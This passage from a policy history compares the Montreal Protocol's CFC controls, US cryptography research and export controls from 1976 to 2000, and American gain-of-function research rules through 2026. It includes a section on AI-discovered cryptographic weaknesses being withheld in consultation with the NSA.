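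Industry's position changed closer to the time of the treaty. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that this served its commercial interests. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were no longer very profitable, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and, because they were harder to make, to face fewer competitors. But customers had no reason to pay more while the old gases were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

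Historians disagree about how far along those substitutes were. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont identified a leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. On this account, available technology made regulation acceptable. Edward (Ted) Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, rejects this account in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). DuPont and its competitors had closed their research programmes around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded. In 1986 DuPont was still repeating its 1979 assessment that substitutes would cost at least twice as much and take ten years to develop. Its industry association had endorsed something like a freeze, but producers protested loudly against a 50% cut. Parson says that the important breakthroughs came only from early 1988 and that the threat of regulation had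 motivated the research.

Parson has the stronger case on timing. A patent on a manufacturing process does not show that a chemical will work in millions of refrigerators, and Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's progress by 1986 as limited. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont revived its research in 1986 and spent more than $30 million on it in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. Still, knowing which chemicals might work probably made a limit easier for a large producer to accept. The cost therefore looked bearable to DuPont in 1986 only if the limit was mild, and even then it was not yet small.

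Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, go further than either side, arguing that governments could have made large cuts in the mid-1970s with technology that already existed or soon would. But several of their examples are replacements that companies announced between 1988 and 1990, after the treaty had given companies a reason to look for them.

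Companies that used CFCs also found the change cheaper than many had feared. The chemicals made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning, or stopped cleaning their circuit boards altogether, instead of waiting for DuPont to sell them a new solvent. Falkner argues that such business decisions shaped the later treaty revisions, because negotiators relied on industry to tell them what was technically feasible. Parson's account and Falkner's are compatible if the first limits prompted the research and its results then made stricter limits possible.

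### Competitors and trade with outsiders

European governments did not copy the 1978 American ban, so their producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. If the United States had acted alone again, its producers could have lost more sales to foreign factories. DuPont therefore preferred a treaty to stricter American rules, and its support depended on assurances that European competitors would gain no advantage. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. The case fits the idea that rivalry favours upstream control when the rule also binds the rival. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the Montreal Protocol put the main producing countries on the same timetable.

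The treaty also discouraged countries from staying outside it. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, an industrial country could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption, so those exports counted against its limit. Members also agreed to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to stop buying them from non-members. A factory that moved to a non-member country to escape the treaty would have lost many of its customers.

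It is hard to tell how much these trade measures mattered, because the treaty also gave countries other reasons to join. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each limit by ten years, and in 1990 the industrial countries agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for complying. By January 1993 the treaty had 83 members, which accounted for more than 90% of world consumption.

### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

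The treaty has removed almost 99% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, according to Willi and colleagues. But a cap works only if governments know what factories are making, and in 2018 scientists found that someone was probably making CFC-11 in secret. CFC-11 emissions in 2014 to 2016 were 25% above their 2002 to 2012 average, according to ACHR News' *The Mysterious Increase in CFC-11 Emissions Has Scientists Baffled*. The amount in the air was still falling, but more slowly than expected.

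The scientists could not immediately identify the cause, partly because old insulating foam was still leaking CFC-11. In 2019 a second team traced a significant portion of the extra emissions to eastern China, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 emissions decline after crackdown*. Monitoring stations had detected production that no country had reported, something nuclear inspectors had failed to do in Iraq before 1991. But the increase had begun around 2013, so scientists took about five years to notice it and another year to locate it.

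China responded by checking an earlier stage of production. It sent inspectors to all 16 of its producers of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and installed equipment to track production and sales in real time, according to the environmental campaign group EIA (2021). It also proposed heavier fines. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to their 2008 to 2012 average. By then the secret production had added somewhere between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in foam and other products, and that gas can still leak.

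## Cryptography: the attempt to control research and export, 1976 to 2000

Governments could limit CFC production because a few companies made the chemicals in large plants. Regulators had no similar production to count in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. Once someone has published an encryption method, any programmer can turn it into software that costs almost nothing to copy. The US government still spent more than twenty years trying to control cryptography before it reached users. By 1981 officials had settled for a voluntary review of research papers, and in 2000 they lifted most of the limits on exports.

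### Public-key cryptography and the NSA's concerns

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of digits, can read it. Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver had to share a secret key beforehand, for example by courier. Armies and embassies could manage this, but a shop could not do it with thousands of customers it had never met.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way around the problem. In a public-key system, each user has two related keys, one published and one secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the owner of the secret key can decrypt it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a working system, RSA, based on two large prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but if they are large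 enough, finding them from their product takes so long that the secret key stays safe.

This open research worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) gave the government's reasons. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, discover that their existing ciphers were weak, or learn something that helped them attack American codes. A single publication could also do damage for a long time, because code equipment stays in service for decades. Some American machines dated from just after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on equipment meant to last until 2030.

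Wallerstein also gave the main argument against secrecy. Businesses increasingly relied on electronic messages, which criminals or foreign agents could alter, and strong public encryption was a defence against this. Encryption was an unusually complete case of dual use, because a cipher that protects a large bank transfer protects a military secret equally well.

### Attempts to control research

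In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, warning that presenting certain papers on cryptography at its upcoming symposium might break the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) attributes the warning to the NSA itself, but Wallerstein cites a Senate committee's finding that Meyer acted on his own initiative.

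The government did use its power over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its engineers. Six months later the Patent Office issued a secrecy order under a 1951 law. If Davida explained his invention to anyone except federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order included no reason or end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew both orders in 1978.

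Grants were another possible control point, as they had been for recombinant DNA. The biologists' main funder had written the safety rules itself, whereas the NSA had to persuade the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much of the cryptography research and wanted it to continue. In 1977 the NSF agreed to send proposals to the NSA for comment, but it would not accept objections without reasons. In 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, warned that publishing the results of projects proposed by Adleman and Rivest could seriously harm national security. The NSA suggested that the two men discuss funding with it instead, but the NSF funded both. Adleman's grant required him to hold back any result that might need classification while officials reviewed it, for up to 60 days. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest.

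According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), the NSA hoped for a law on cryptography like the "born secret" rule for atomic research. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA before publication. It rejected this, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary.

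In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Both author and journal could ignore the outcome. Davida, the only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

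By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. Vermeer counts the arrangement as an early success because academics accepted that the government had a legitimate interest. Diffie and Landau call the NSA's campaign "a dramatic failure". These assessments differ mostly over what the NSA was trying to achieve. It gained cooperation on routine papers but no power to stop what it feared most, a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough.

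A few dozen researchers worked in the field, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA could have read every paper, but it had little power over the researchers. A small group of producers is therefore a control point only if the regulator has some power over them.

### Export licences and the 40-bit limit

The government had more power over companies that sold abroad. It listed nearly all encryption as a munition, so the State Department, advised by the NSA, had to approve each export. An exporter had to name the customer, and approval could take weeks or months. The department did not have to consider whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. Courts also could not review its decision to list a product as a munition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

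No federal law limited encryption inside the United States, but the export rules weakened it there too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and designers had to build security into a product from the start. Selling a strong version at home and a weak one elsewhere cost money and made it obvious to foreign customers that they were getting the inferior product. Many companies therefore made a single version, weak enough to export. The export rules thus controlled how products for the American market were developed, without a vote in Congress on domestic encryption.

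In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a software company, agreed on faster approval for products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1, so a 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, about a trillion. A personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of values. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's own Data Encryption Standard, therefore has 2<sup>16</sup> (about 65,000) times as many, and the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to try them.

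Even weak encryption made eavesdropping harder. An interception system has only a fraction of a second to select messages to record, and it cannot search encrypted text. If most traffic used 40-bit keys, the NSA could break any message it chose but could no longer sort through all of them. Businesses had to protect plans and personnel records for much longer than a month. Faster computers also made any fixed limit on key length out of date. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

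### PGP and the Clipper chip

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It used much longer keys than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated whether he had broken export law. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. Officials did not try to stop the book. They had also let another programmer, Philip Karn, export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the same code. Prosecutors dropped the PGP investigation in January 1996 without giving a reason.

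In 1993 the Clinton administration instead offered stronger encryption that the government could still decrypt. Its Clipper chip, designed for telephones, used an 80-bit key, which was more than 16 million times harder to guess than a 56-bit key. Each chip also had its own permanent key, which the government split into halves and stored with two separate agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent that call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves of the permanent key, recover the key for the call and listen.

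Officials tried to preserve wiretapping by controlling a product's design, but the government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard, and few people bought it. Foreign customers had little reason to want telephones that American officials could tap, and criminals could use something else. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could send a false data block that the receiving device would accept, and so keep the strong encryption while blocking the government's access.

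### Deemed exports and the dispute over code as speech

Export law could also apply to a conversation inside the United States. The rules covered technical information as well as goods, and they treated sharing controlled information with a foreigner as sending it abroad, which is called a *deemed export*. An American engineer who explained a controlled cipher to an Indian colleague in California could need the same licence as one who sent the details to India. Officials had applied such limits to open scientific meetings in the United States because foreigners might attend, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Meyer's 1977 letter relied on the same idea.

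Two academics challenged the export rules under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal trial court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. An appeals court agreed in May 1999.

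That victory has no force as precedent, because in September 1999 the appeals court withdrew its opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the case returned to the trial court. The judge dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the export rules so that he could post encryption programs on his course website. He lost in 1998, when a trial judge held that source code was mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That ruling still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. But the judges did not strike down the export rules. They sent the case back for reconsideration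 under the relaxed version, and said that a court could weigh the government's security interests against the right to speak. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects source code.

### Why the government lifted the controls

In May 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded in a report that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, and those thirteen judged that the country could debate the policy without the secret details. This made it harder for officials to reply that critics would change their minds if they knew what the NSA knew. The committee wanted to relax export controls gradually but not abolish them, and to make products with 56-bit keys easy to export.

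That October President Clinton announced that commercial encryption would come off the munitions list and be regulated by the Commerce Department, whose ordinary rules are milder. The change was smaller than it looked. According to Diffie and Landau, the staff who handled the licences moved to Commerce too, and the Justice Department gained a vote on export policy. Companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop, within two years, *key recovery*, a way for someone other than the user to obtain the key.

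In 1998 the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell encryption of any key length to non-government customers after a one-time technical review, except in seven countries it listed as supporters of terrorism. It published the new rules in January 2000. That October it further eased sales to 23 countries, including all members of the European Union, even when the buyer was a government.

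The availability of encryption abroad was probably the most important reason. According to WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, a law firm's note from 2000, buyers could easily get comparable products from countries with weaker controls. American companies were losing sales, and determined foreign users could still obtain strong encryption. The United States tried to solve this by getting competing countries to adopt controls too. In December 1998 the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. But Koops reports in *Crypto Law Survey* that the agreement left free software uncontrolled and that its members lifted the 64-bit limit two years later. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which had put the main CFC producers under the same limits, the Wassenaar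 agreement left strong encryption available.

Commercial demand also changed the politics. In the 1970s most customers for encryption were governments. By the late 1990s banks, shops and hospitals needed it for ordinary business over the internet, and the software industry had allies in Congress. Several House committees approved a bill to loosen the controls, but two others made it stricter, and no bill passed.

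The lawsuits probably affected when the government relaxed its controls more than whether it did. It had begun to relax them in 1996, before any appeals court had ruled against it. But its largest concession came four months after the Bernstein decision of May 1999, at a time when officials risked losing the whole licensing system in court.

### What the controls achieved and what remains

Officials had a better case than the collapse of the controls suggests. They argued that the United States should not speed up the spread of strong encryption just because some of it was available elsewhere. A foreign government that wanted strong encryption could probably get it, but many ordinary users accepted whatever their software provided. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, concede that it was "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography both abroad and at home. Vermeer agrees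 that it very likely slowed the worldwide spread of encryption. Even a few years' delay was valuable to an agency that collects large volumes of foreign messages.

The same delay left American companies and citizens less protected, and some of the damage outlasted the rules. Engineers had built weak "export-grade" encryption options into shared standards so that American products could work with those sold abroad. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, and that an attacker could force a connection to use one and then break the encryption. Vermeer also links the practice to flaws found in 2023 in a radio standard used by emergency services.

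The government did not restore the old limits after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Diffie and Landau, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*). But it still wanted to read encrypted messages, and Vermeer describes later attempts to insert hidden weaknesses, known as backdoors, into cryptographic standards.

Some upstream controls survive. The government still classifies encryption designed for military use as a munition, and companies must submit certain commercial products for review or report their sales. Exports to embargoed countries remain restricted, and the Patent Office can still issue secrecy orders. Export law still covers deemed exports, although in 1999 the government stopped requiring licences for foreigners who worked on encryption at American companies. The government has also applied export law to newer kinds of software, placing an export control on Anthropic's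 AI models in June 2026.

### Withheld discoveries in December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They also began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The weaknesses do not affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

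In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks openly because, unlike the December findings, they did not affect any system in use. On 2 December, the NSA had already urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In that notice, which Tsai quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the agency mentioned the companies' discoveries and warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to decrypt later.

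The NSA wanted to slow the spread of strong ciphers in the 1970s, but in 2026 it was asking people to adopt stronger ones while the companies kept quiet about how to attack the weaker ones. This secrecy has a clearer purpose, because it gives users time to switch. But *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) warns that the public has to work from fragments of information, and that rushing to replace encryption could be expensive and take important systems offline.

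The government also went beyond withholding results. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) is less sure that all three complied, and reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive research and requiring companies to show it significant findings first. The second requirement would resemble the compulsory review that the Study Group rejected in 1981. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement could exclude many of the companies' foreign experts.

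OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". But the NSA has one advantage it lacked in 1977, because a few American companies own the most capable models and have cooperated. How long that advantage lasts depends on how soon others can find the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

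## Gain-of-function research: from laboratory safety to deciding which experiments proceed, 2011 to 2026

American officials once asked cryptographers to submit their papers for review before publication, and in 2011 they made a similar request about two bird flu studies whose experiments were already finished. Over the next fifteen years, the government moved its decision from the manuscript to the grant application, and in July 2026 it announced that it would not fund some kinds of experiment. The recombinant DNA rules of 1976 had prohibited a few experiments but mostly governed how laboratories worked, while the newer policies also address whether an experiment should happen.

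### What "gain of function" means

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines a gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes often happen in nature. Uncontroversial laboratory examples include bacteria that make human insulin and a flu strain that vaccine makers have adapted to grow well in eggs. In political debate, the term usually refers only to altering a germ that could cause a pandemic so that it is deadlier or easier to catch.

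Regulators have to decide which experiments to restrict, and they have no numerical threshold like the 8 kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors use. A list of dangerous germs is easy to apply but misses any germ that isn't on it. A rule based on an experiment's expected results covers unlisted germs, but it requires scientists to predict those results while they are still uncertain.

### The bird flu papers of 2011

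H5N1 is a bird flu virus. By 2011 it was known to have infected only a few hundred people, mostly through contact with poultry, but more than half of them had died. It did not spread easily from person to person. That year two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses should cause alarm.

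The government sent the manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals waited while officials tried, without success, to find a workable way to send those details only to people who needed them. In March 2012 the board read revised versions and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months. The Dutch government had meanwhile treated Fouchier's manuscript as a sensitive export and required him to get a licence before sending it to *Science*.

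Reviewing the papers at this stage could do little, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference and the viruses were in freezers in two countries. Withholding the details might have hindered someone who wanted to copy the work, but it would not have prevented a laboratory accident.

### The 2012 pause and the first decisions before funding

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop this type of work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. Like the biologists who wrote the Berg letter in 1974, they were restricting their own research. However, Fouchier and Kawaoka had already done the disputed experiments, and the group's statement defended the work as safe and important. The halt was meant more to allow time for public discussion than to warn of danger.

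In March 2012 the government issued a policy on *dual-use research of concern*, meaning life sciences research that someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. Agencies had to check the projects they funded involving any of 15 listed germs and toxins for seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making a germ more harmful or resistant to treatment. When they found one, they agreed on safeguards with the researchers. Officials could write the policy quickly because a National Research Council committee had listed seven similar "experiments of concern" in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001.

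Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reported that two more documents came out in February 2013, a month after the researchers ended their halt. One proposed that universities screen their own work for the same dangers. The other moved the government from supervising laboratories to choosing between experiments, but only for proposals likely to produce an H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Before NIH could fund such a proposal, its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), would consider whether the benefits justified the risk and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

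### The accidents of 2014

Three mishaps at federal laboratories became public in the summer of 2014. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta had sent out anthrax bacteria they wrongly believed were dead, and dozens of staff may have been exposed. A storage room on the NIH campus held forgotten vials of smallpox, some of it still alive. The CDC then disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory.

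Nobody fell ill, and none of the three mishaps involved a gain-of-function experiment. They mattered to the debate because they happened at leading government laboratories, and defenders of the ferret studies had relied on the argument that strict containment works. In July a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic germs until someone had assessed the risks. In reply, another group organised to defend the research.

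On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 18 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022). Officials wanted some of this work to continue, and NIH soon exempted seven of the projects, including some to develop laboratory animals for testing MERS treatments.

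The government used the pause to commission a study of risks and benefits, but experts' estimates of the risk differed enormously. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated in 2014 that a laboratory doing such work would cause an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths a year. Such an average can be large even when an accident is very unlikely, since a one in 10,000 chance of 20 million deaths averages out to 2,000 deaths. Fouchier replied that an accident in his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had started from infection rates across American laboratories, whereas Fouchier took into account his own laboratory's precautions, such as vaccinating staff. Neither side could check the crucial figure, the chance that an altered virus would spread among people, without an actual outbreak.

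### The 2017 framework and its three reviews

In December 2017 HHS adopted a new framework and NIH lifted the pause. The framework covered *enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, meaning germs that scientists had made more contagious or more harmful and that were likely to spread widely and cause severe disease. It excluded natural strains and ordinary surveillance and vaccine work. A funding agency that wanted to support such research had to refer the proposal to a panel at HHS. The panel checked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would do, whether the team could work safely, and whether the project was ethically justifiable. It then advised the agency, which could reject the advice.

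By January 2023 the panel had reviewed three proposals, all referred by NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Scientists may have proposed very few dangerous experiments, or agencies may have failed to refer them. Nobody outside could tell which, because agencies had to refer work "reasonably anticipated" to create such a germ and HHS had set no standard for what that meant. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended setting one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. GAO also wanted HHS to tell the public how the reviews worked and what expertise the reviewers had.

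Critics had complained about secrecy since 2019, when journalists found that HHS had approved new H5N1 projects without announcing it. Companies and researchers have legitimate secrets, and a detailed public file could help someone with bad intentions, but these concerns hardly justify withholding general information about risk reviews. GAO returned to the subject in 2026. Some HHS officials told it that they supported sharing this general information, but the department still did not always do so.

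### COVID-19 and the 2024 policy

Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus behind COVID-19 first reached people from animals or through a laboratory accident. The political dispute in the United States was partly about that question and partly about an NIH grant that had funded, through an American organisation, work altering bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Those viruses were only distantly related to the pandemic virus, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a repost of a *Science* article.

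Starting in 2021, Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had paid for the work, denied that it was gain-of-function research. Paul was using the broad meaning of the term and Fauci the narrow official one, so each was right under the definition he used.

The pandemic also exposed a gap in the 2017 framework. A virus less deadly than H5N1 can still kill millions of people if it spreads easily enough. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) report that critics of risky research saw this as strengthening the case for overseeing a broader range of viruses. The advisory board began discussing reforms in January 2020 but put them on hold so that its members could work on the pandemic.

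In May 2024 the White House combined the rules on dual-use research and on germs that could cause pandemics into a single policy, which required special review for more experiments. The policy was narrower than a 2023 draft that had alarmed many scientists, and universities had a year to prepare for it. Lipsitch gave it an A minus for clarity, but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects.

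### The executive order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also called for guidance to suspend federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, and to end such funding in China and other "countries of concern". It listed seven outcomes that closely resemble those on the 2012 list, but did not restrict them to particular germs. An experiment was covered if it sought or achieved one of these outcomes and "could result in significant societal consequences".

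NIH had to decide which of its existing grants fitted this description. Its infectious disease institute made a list, and staff then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's leadership called the removals inappropriate and ordered a pause for every project on the original list, according to a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. By late July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and a letter to the White House identified another 172 for possible suspension. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards.

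Tuberculosis research probably came up so often because of the outcome about resistance to treatment. Scientists who study how a tuberculosis drug works often study bacteria that resist it. This has little in common with making a bird flu virus spread between mammals, but the wording could cover both.

The 120 days ended in early September 2025 with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts and favoured tight limits, told Reason (2025) that this was "very disappointing". The 2025 suspension served as the policy for almost another year.

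### The funding ban of July 2026

The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), published on 20 July, bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad, and for any life sciences research in countries of concern. It covers research that has "a substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes, even if the scientist doesn't intend that outcome. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

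Suppose a biologist wants to study how a virus becomes resistant to a drug. Resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes, so the biologist next asks whether the result could seriously harm public health, farming, the economy, security or the environment. If experts would expect such a result with more than a trivial likelihood, the work is "potential" dangerous research. A university committee of at least five specialists then helps write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to keep the experiment from producing the dangerous outcome. The funding agency sends both to a single national review body, which should respond within 90 days.

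If the biologist decides that the project isn't covered, he or she must sign a statement saying so, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of these statements each year. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Breaking the rules can cost a researcher or a whole university up to five years of federal life sciences funding.

The main American rules since 2012 differ in what they cover as well as in how strict they are:

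| Rule | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Seven kinds of effect, in work with 15 listed germs and toxins | Funder and researcher agree safeguards |
| 2014 pause | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals | No new funding |
| 2017 framework | Enhancing germs likely to spread widely and cause severe disease | HHS advises the funder |
| 2024 policy | Both dual-use research and enhanced pandemic germs | Overtaken by the 2025 order |
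| 2026 policy | Seven kinds of outcome with any biological agent, if serious harm to society could follow | No federal funding; unclear cases go to a national review body |

The 2017 reviewers could approve a dangerous experiment if its benefits were large enough. The 2026 policy appears to rule this out, since the safety plan must ensure that no dangerous research takes place. But a footnote to the policy's definition of dangerous research allows officials to weigh the value of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments. Officials may therefore still weigh benefits when they decide which research counts as dangerous.

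The new system was not fully running by late 2026. The review body was due in mid-October and the agencies' instructions to universities in mid-November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until both were in place, and NIH had apparently not issued its instructions by early December. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposed replacing the agency's recombinant DNA guidelines with a biosafety policy for all biological hazards. That draft continues the older approach of making laboratories safe but reduces the requirements for low-risk work.

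### Private laboratories and Congress

As in 1976, the federal rules bind only institutions that take federal money. A university that does must now report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though refusing may count against it if it later seeks federal money. Trump's 2025 order called for a strategy on private research within 180 days, including a proposal for any legislation it needed. The 2026 policy leaves the matter to a working group and states that stopping all such research would take legislation. Purely computational work, such as designing an organism with AI, is also outside the ban unless it involves a country or institution of concern. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House will convene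 a group of agencies to monitor it.

Congress has done less than the presidents. A December 2022 spending law gave the 2025 order its basis for cutting off research in countries of concern. Senator Paul's Risky Research Review Act would go further by creating a separate executive-branch board to examine proposals for high-risk research. The Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025) reported that a Senate committee approved the bill 11 to 2 in July 2025, and that an earlier version had passed the same committee but never reached the floor. The bill tracker in AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since that vote.

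Rules left to the executive are easy to change. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH policy official, told the Senate that science moves fast enough to require "flexible, responsive oversight instruments". NIH had used that flexibility well when it relaxed the recombinant DNA rules as evidence came in. The president, however, discarded a gain-of-function policy the day before it was due to start, and no new evidence about the risk explained the timing.

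### The virologists' objection and the biosecurity reply

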